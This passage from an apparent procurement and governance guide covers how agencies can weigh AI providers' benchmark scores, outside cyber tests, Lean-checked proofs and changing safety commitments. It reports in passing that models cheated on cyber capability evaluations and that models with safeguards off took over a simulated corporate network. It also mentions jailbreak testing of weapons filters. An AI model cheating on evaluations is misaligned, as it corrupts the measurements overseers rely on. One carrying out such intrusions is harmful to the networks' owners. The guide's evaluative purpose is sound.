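An admission is weaker as an argument for believing the rest of the report, because a company that chooses what to admit can also choose what to leave out. Before publishing, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review a section of the draft with access to internal messages and documents. The review, which Anthropic printed, described the section as candid overall but more reassuring in one place than the full record supports. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. The model is hardly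 an independent reviewer of its maker's claims about it, but the criticism went against Anthropic's interest, and Anthropic called it fair.

An agency can lower its confidence in a safeguard after a provider admits a problem with it, without penalising the provider for the admission. The simplest way is to ask every bidder the same question, such as "In the past year, has any safeguard described in your published documents failed to run on any part of your traffic, and how did you check?" A bidder gives a useful answer if it found a gap and fixed it, or if it can show that it searched and found nothing. The agency can then mark down only the bidders that can't say whether they looked.

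## Checking capability claims and benchmark scores

Safety conclusions and purchasing decisions often start from a capability score. The score depends on both the model and how the tester ran the test, so two honest testers can publish very different scores for the same model.

Suppose Orrin Labs announces that Orrin 4 solves 62 per cent of the tasks in a public programming test. The company's staff had to make at least six choices to get that figure.

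| Choice | How it can move the score | What the agency should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An experimental version may do better than the one on sale. | Would we get this version? |
| Instructions | Worked examples and hints about the format usually help. | Did the models in the comparison have the same instructions? |
| Tools | A model that can run its own code can find and fix mistakes. | Would our staff have the same tools? |
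| Attempts | More attempts mean more chances of a success. | Does the score count first attempts or the best of several? |
| Computing budget | A low limit cuts off long tasks before the model finishes. | Was the score still rising when the test stopped? |
| Grader | A lenient grader accepts wrong answers, and a rigid one rejects right answers in an unexpected format. | Who marked the answers, and did anyone check the marking? |

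The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a benchmark score. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent, of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. A company could truthfully publish either figure. The higher one is relevant to a hacker, who needs only one success and can tell when an attempt has worked. An office worker who asks for a summary of a contract can't tell which of ten versions is right, so the lower figure is more relevant to her.

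The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI also reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A reader who sees only "first to complete" could easily think the model is much more reliable at such attacks than it was in this test.

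Small gaps between models' benchmark scores often don't show that one model is better. On AISI's hardest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 70 per cent will usually score from 61 to 79. A procurement rule that gives extra points for first place would mostly reward luck when the leaders are this close.

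Models also sometimes cheat on evaluations. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A grader that checks only the final answer will count an answer obtained by cheating as a success, so the agency should also ask whether anyone read the records of the runs.

### Publishing the best of several tries

Chance gives a company a way to raise its score without improving its model. Suppose Orrin Labs has ten variants of Orrin 4, all equally good, and each would solve 80 per cent of an endless supply of tasks. It tests each variant on a separate random sample of 400 tasks. The scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of

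√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, at 83.1 per cent. Orrin Labs can then publish that score and keep quiet about the other nine.

| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best one, in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
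| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 84.0% |

If a rival's model would solve 82 per cent of the tasks and the rival tests it only once, the rival will rank below Orrin Labs more often than not.

Orrin Labs could correct for this by retesting its winner on fresh tasks, where the score would fall back to 80 per cent on average. If the variants do differ in quality, some of the gain is real, and the second test gives an idea of how much. The agency therefore needs to know how many variants Orrin Labs tried, and whether the published score comes from the test that picked the winner or from a later one.

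### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known case of this occurred in 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models that April, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second. But the version on the leaderboard was an experimental model that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people could not download. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy. They also tested the public version, which ranked about 32nd.

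Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of the Arena covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. It found that a few favoured providers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten. The audit found no private tests by academic laboratories.

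To measure how much luck affected the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above their mean. Real variants differ more than copies do, as with two versions of a larger model that scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

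Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The study's figures for a simulation also conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20 variants. Neither problem affects the experiment with identical copies, which is the most convincing part of the study.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every submitted score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three per provider. The operators replied that it made no sense to show scores for models the public can't try, though they agreed to change how they choose models to show visitors. Unless a leaderboard discloses how many variants a provider tested, readers should assume it tested several. Some providers have since published more context for their scores. In 2026, OpenAI reported a score on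 newly collected tasks beside one on an older test, and disclosed roughly how many mathematics problems its model had attempted.

### Leaked questions

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many public tests and discussions of them. If Orrin 4 had memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the questions and could solve half of the rest, it would score 60 per cent (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) on the test but only 50 per cent on new questions.

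According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. It scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Leaked answers could explain part of the difference, because descriptions of old flaws circulate online. But the new flaws may be harder, and noze's own explanation is that the old test had become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI could check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the new set, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

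Whatever the cause, an agency worried about flaws that nobody has written up yet should quote the 39 per cent.

A provider can also train for a test without having its questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those that Arena visitors ask. Its win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when 70 per cent of the mixture came from the Arena. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together had received less than a third.

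### Cheap tests and scores that are too low

A low computing budget, like other weak testing, can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate AI agents, especially the newest ones. An agent uses tokens at every step, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester records a failure on a task the model might have completed with a higher limit.

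On software engineering tasks, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 per cent. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the leading models on cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Recent progress also looked about 60 per cent faster with the larger limit. An agency that relied on tests with the smaller limit would therefore underestimate the current risk and wait too long to reassess it.

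More computing doesn't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

The budget matters mainly for claims that a model can't do something. For those claims, the agency should ask for scores at two or more budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the provider has found only a minimum for the model's ability.

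### Proofs that a computer can check

A few capability claims require almost no trust in the company that makes them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Many came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person or an AI writes out the theorem and every step in Lean, and a checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can run the checker. Since a false proof would almost never pass, the likelihood ratio is very large and the result reaches evidence grade 4.

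Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one described in English. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that mathematicians need to judge a result's assumptions and significance. This takes expertise, but usually far less time than checking a long proof by hand.

The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, found in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers had such code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. Because the first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of results, a document that cites either should specify which measure it uses.

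The remaining manuscripts contain written arguments that experts can read, so they are grade 2 until an independent mathematician has worked through them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit. It also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company had warned readers that results without a Lean check might contain errors.

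Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn when outside mathematicians had barely started reading them, so that count can't be used as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, because checked and unchecked manuscripts deserve very different weight and most readers saw a single headline number.

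International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Such selection would make a benchmark score almost meaningless, but a checked proof remains valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. The selection does affect any claim about how often the model succeeds. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9 per cent, but one group may cover several problems or only part of one. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, and without them nobody outside the company can work out a reliable success rate.

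### An outside test of OpenAI's cybersecurity rating

Most capabilities can't be proved in this way, and the best available evidence for them is a test by a competent outsider. OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra began as the company's own judgment. The rating applies when a model can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. AISI tested that model and its successor on a demanding task and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

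Zero Energy is a simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it no help beyond stating the objective.

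| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault ended one further GPT-6 Astra run early. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about performance in these conditions. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would complete every run in about one in 20 sets of twelve. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

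AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The models therefore started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise". The results are good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in. The mistake is unlikely to explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

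Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to the intrusion, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real company networks. But AISI notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

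AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's rating. That seems right, because finding an unplanned route through a hardened network is close to the ability the rating describes, but one simulated network without active defenders falls short of "many well-defended systems". Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, adds evidence from a different test in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

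AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so none of this is evidence about them. OpenAI reports in its account of launch preparations that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick the model into helping. That is the company's own figure, and a governance document shouldn't present it beside AISI's result as if AISI had confirmed both.

The NCSC's response shows how to use such evidence well. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He judged it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. That step is proportionate even if the models turn out to be worse at breaking into networks than at moving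 around inside them.

### What Evaluation Cards record about a score

Few scores receive this much outside attention. For the rest, *Evaluation Cards* can at least help readers find out what is missing. The project covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 published results, and it traces each score to a specific part of a test and the method used to mark it. For instance, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers only to accuracy on the advanced section of the MATH-500 benchmark.

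Each record shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or testers are comparable. In the project's own analysis, 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting. Every result for AI agents lacked the limits on the run, so a reader can't tell whether AISI's warning about low-budget tests applies. Some developers may have published details that the project's sources left out.

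For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold. A reader who finds only one score should therefore be wary of small differences, even if she has no reason to distrust the company that published it.

*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition's guide for officials, describes a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact". It suggests that an official can responsibly write that the project's database contained no safety evaluations of a certain model on a given date, but not that the model is the safest, because the project doesn't certify or rank models.

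### One claim in four forms

The claim that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help could reach an agency in four forms. The first three already exist in some version, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Form | What the agency can examine | Grade | What it could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | OpenAI's statement and its "critical" rating | 1 | "OpenAI states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself." |
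| System card with its method | Scores, together with the tasks, tools, attempts and budget | 2, if the card gives enough of these | "Astra scored 39 per cent in OpenAI's test on recent flaws, under the conditions described in its card." |
| Outsider's own run | AISI's account of the design, runs and setup error | 3 | "AISI found that Astra, with safeguards off and a foothold inside, took over a hardened simulated network in all 11 completed runs." |
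| Public artefact | A working attack and the software it targets, published after the maker has fixed the flaw | 4 | "This attack works on the unpatched version of the program." |

The claim about the public attack is the most certain but also the narrowest. Anyone could run the attack and confirm that it works, but this wouldn't show whether Astra found the flaw alone or an engineer pointed it out. Similarly, a Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but not how much help the model had. An agency deciding whether to strengthen its network should give most weight to AISI's test, because people outside OpenAI set the task and know what help the model received.

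## Roadmaps, commitments and documents that change

Nobody can check a provider's plans and forecasts until the date arrives, whereas a benchmark score reports a test that has already taken place. Before citing a plan or forecast, a governance writer needs to know how firmly the provider has bound itself and how it has treated similar statements in the past. She also needs a way to notice if the wording later changes.

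### Four kinds of statement about the future

One company's documents can contain statements ranging from guesses to promises. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of dated goals that Anthropic publishes alongside the framework.

| Kind | Example from Anthropic | What would count against it | What a governance document may infer |
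|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | By early 2027 its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. | Very little, because "plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities | The company takes the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. |
| Goal | By 1 January 2027 it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help. | The date passes without such a system. | The company is probably working on it. |
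| Conditional commitment | If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | The condition holds and the company goes ahead without the argument. | What the company would do if the condition held and the company agreed that it held |
| Unconditional commitment | It will publish a risk report every three to six months. | Six months pass without one. | The company will do it unless it changes the policy first. |

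The verb in a statement doesn't reliably show whether the statement is a commitment or a goal. In the February roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it "will establish" a method for finding jailbreaks, which sounds like a promise. But in the policy, it describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A drafter who quotes only the roadmap would present a goal as a commitment.

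Readers of a conditional commitment have to consider how likely the condition is to hold and who decides whether it does. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions about competitors apply, and will have to use its judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency puts the chance that a condition will hold at 0.3, the chance that the company will recognise this at 0.6, and the chance that it will then keep its word at 0.9. The chance that the promise leads to a delay is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.16. An agency that remembers only "we will delay" would probably assume a chance closer to 0.9.

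In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's list of conditions does not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. Anthropic has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list does not cover, but this is a statement of attitude, and it would be hard to hold the company to it.

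Even an unconditional commitment lasts only as long as the policy that contains it. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July it has promised unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones to the rest of that group. Anthropic announced the change and explained it, so it broke no promise, but anyone who cites the February wording as the current commitment is wrong.

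Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The company meets its duties under laws such as SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is the first place to look for a commitment with legal force.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and many readers thought it contained an unconditional promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Each level of dangerous capability required a set of safeguards, and Anthropic would stop if it couldn't put them in place in time.

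Version 3.0 no longer has that language. Anthropic now lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced the roadmap and the regular risk reports.

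In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards it would eventually need, and cited a RAND report that found the highest security standard "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

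Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He also argues that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument in some circumstances, but it presumably also decides whether the argument is strong. Williams and Freund also worry about Anthropic grading itself, and they fear that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding comparable reports.

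Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more positively than they had at first. The old promise had always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency" and which Anthropic widened in the second version to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

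That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't help someone who had cited the old policy as a reason to expect a pause. The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the capability levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. The policy did get results when less was at stake. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop the filters against biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025. A voluntary commitment therefore seems to be fairly good evidence of what a provider will do when that requires a moderate sacrifice, but poor evidence when keeping the commitment means falling behind.

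The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its collection can't show how often companies kept their commitments.

### Scoring the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic promised to grade its progress on the roadmap openly, and it has published enough for others to grade it too. Its *Previous goals* archive contains the first wording of each former goal, later versions and the outcome. The table covers the seven goals that Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026. The last column compares each reported outcome with the first published wording and date.

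| First wording, in brief | First target | Later changes | Reported outcome | Anthropic's grade | Grade against the first wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects (set 19 February) | 1 April 2026 | None | Two projects under way by 2 April | Completed | Met, give or take a day |
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none (19 February) | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March. On 5 May, Anthropic announced that it would set no new goal. | Completed | Met |
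| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with a first analysis of costs and timelines (2 April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Inventory made and prototype environments built | Completed | Four and a half months late |
| Build a prototype that provably ties outputs to one set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (2 April) | 30 September 2026 | "Provable inference" became "inference verification". | Prototype runs on production systems. | Completed | Met, if its check counts as proof |
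| Share ambitious proposals for managing AI risks worldwide (19 February) | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic counts its Advanced AI Framework, in an entry dated 8 July. | Completed | Probably met, perhaps a week late |
| Keep Claude's Constitution up to date, check training data against it and thoroughly test the alignment assessments (19 February) | 1 October 2026 | Looser deadline for updates from 10 July | Constitution and assessments kept up, less testing than intended, routine data checks stopped | Retired | Partly met |
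| Find jailbreaks of filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all bug-bounty participants together (19 February) | 1 January 2027 | None | An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. | Completed early | Met early for biology, no result given for chemistry |

The most impressive result is on the jailbreak goal. Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September and paid outsiders to find flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

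The comparison is narrower than the goal, though. It covered only filters against biological weapons, and it measured the system against the best single entry for each question, while the goal referred to the participants' collective ability. Anthropic was also the contest's judge, and it has promised a fuller account. A governance document can cite the result as Anthropic's report of its own test.

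A deadline can slip for a respectable reason. In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for its secure research environment by 138 days because it wanted the same people to work on more basic security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. The new date was still within six months of the project's start, as Anthropic had expected in the February version of its roadmap. But for nearly three months the roadmap page wrongly gave the new date as 15 September, until the company corrected it on 29 July. In May, Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

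Anthropic retired the alignment goal 18 days after its target date. By then it had kept Claude's Constitution, which sets out the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, public. It had also made interpretability part of its alignment assessments, which it had been only moderately confident of achieving. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

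That is a sensible reason to stop a check, and Anthropic disclosed it. But "retired" sounds neutral, and the result in the February wording was mixed. Anthropic had also changed the same goal earlier. At first, it aimed to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. From July, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the 90 days start later.

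The choice of grading changes what a reader should expect from the next goal. A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another success at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Anthropic counts six of seven goals as completed, which gives a probability of 7/9, or 0.78. Its own account shows that three were completed on time as first worded: the project launch, the retention report and the prototype. That count, which ignores a possible one-day delay and accepts the prototype's check as proof, gives 4/9, or 0.44. The small chatbot trial in the earlier example required a probability of at least 0.75, so only Anthropic's count would justify a similar step.

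Seven goals are a small sample, and some were easier than others. Anthropic had been "highly confident" about starting the projects and writing the retention report, which were both first steps. The retention goal also counts as met only under its detailed wording, because Anthropic had promised new goals in the summary above it.

Three of the February goals remain open, and they look harder than the others. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have the automated attack investigations and to keep central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. These dates have not changed since the roadmap first appeared, when Mowshowitz recorded them. In October, Anthropic extended the security goal to data centres and computing platforms and added two policy goals, due on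 15 December and 15 January. It can meet the second, on the pace of AI development, without publishing a proposal if it explains why it decided not to.

Few other providers publish enough for a table like this. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score only 51 per cent, almost triple the median. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found no explanation from xAI for any of four revisions to its framework. An agency comparing suppliers should not treat a mixed scorecard as worse than a missing one, just as it should not treat an admission of failed safeguards as worse than silence.

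### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has also said it met a dated goal, but there is much less on record about what the goal was. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the goal to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant that works at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal according to its own measurements.

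OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gives this definition in the same post in which it announces success. Unless OpenAI can point to an equally specific definition from 2025, a reader can't rule out that the company fitted the definition to the system it had.

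Most of the published measurements concern how much researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. As eWeek notes, that figure shows how much work OpenAI gives agents but doesn't measure how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

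The success rate on researchers' tasks is closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That is compatible with work "under human direction", but the definition mentions tasks of a few days, and eight hours is one working day. OpenAI also does not state a minimum success rate for meeting the goal.

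In the same post, OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' work into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works on tasks that someone else has defined. It is also a reason not to equate "research intern" with "automated research". A governance document can report that OpenAI says it has reached its intern goal, if it includes the definition, but it can't cite the announcement as evidence that the 2028 goal is on schedule.

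### How far companies kept their White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) test voluntary promises more widely in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight commitments on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

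The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

A zero means the search did not find enough public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment on model weights was a poor fit for them. The study also can't show whether a company with a high score did anything it would not have done anyway.

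The wording of the commitments made them hard to score. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then released, and it didn't specify what evidence would show that a company had complied. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months. A governance writer can apply the same tests to any voluntary commitment. If she can't tell from the text what evidence would show that the commitment had been met, she should treat it as a statement of intention.

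### Changes that the company's own account leaves out

Readers can score a developer against the first wording of its commitments only if they can find out when that wording changes. Zhu measured how often companies tell them in their own explanations of new versions. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks (43 files) and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting anything from "must" to "may" as a commitment.

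A change counts as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone, such as a changelog or an announcement. If the account identifies the change and its direction, the change is announced. If it names only the commitment or the group it belongs to, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the two versions of the silent revision rate are

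strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Microsoft announced three of the 21 material changes in its 2026 revision, partially announced five and left out 13. The omission rate is therefore 86 per cent (18/21) on the strict count, which includes the partial announcements, and 62 per cent (13/21) on the lenient count, which does not. In one partial case, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updated the framework, when it had moved from a discussion every six months to one at least every twelve.

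| Result | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 per cent unannounced, strict rate | 252 of 392 material changes | The eight revisions that came with an account |
| 30 per cent unannounced, lenient rate | 118 of 392 | The same eight revisions |
| 75 per cent weakened, removed or moved to another document | 230 of 306 | Changes to existing commitments in all twelve revisions |

The 75 per cent figure shows that when an existing commitment changes, it is more likely to get weaker than stronger, which is what matters to someone who has cited it. The figure doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened as a whole, because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, just under half of all material changes weakened or removed something.

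Some of the changes are substantial. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its definition of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version replaced this promise with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Meta seriously weakened its response to a high risk, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it stated the change openly.

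Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced on the strict measure. Anthropic had already weakened part of the pause promise in October 2024, when it replaced a general commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this in its account. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, does help. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions but did not for version 3.0.

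On the strict measure, companies also left out weakenings more often than strengthenings, 70 per cent of the time compared with 52 per cent. On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33 per cent compared with 30 per cent. Companies may be vaguer about weakenings, but the study doesn't show that they hide them more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

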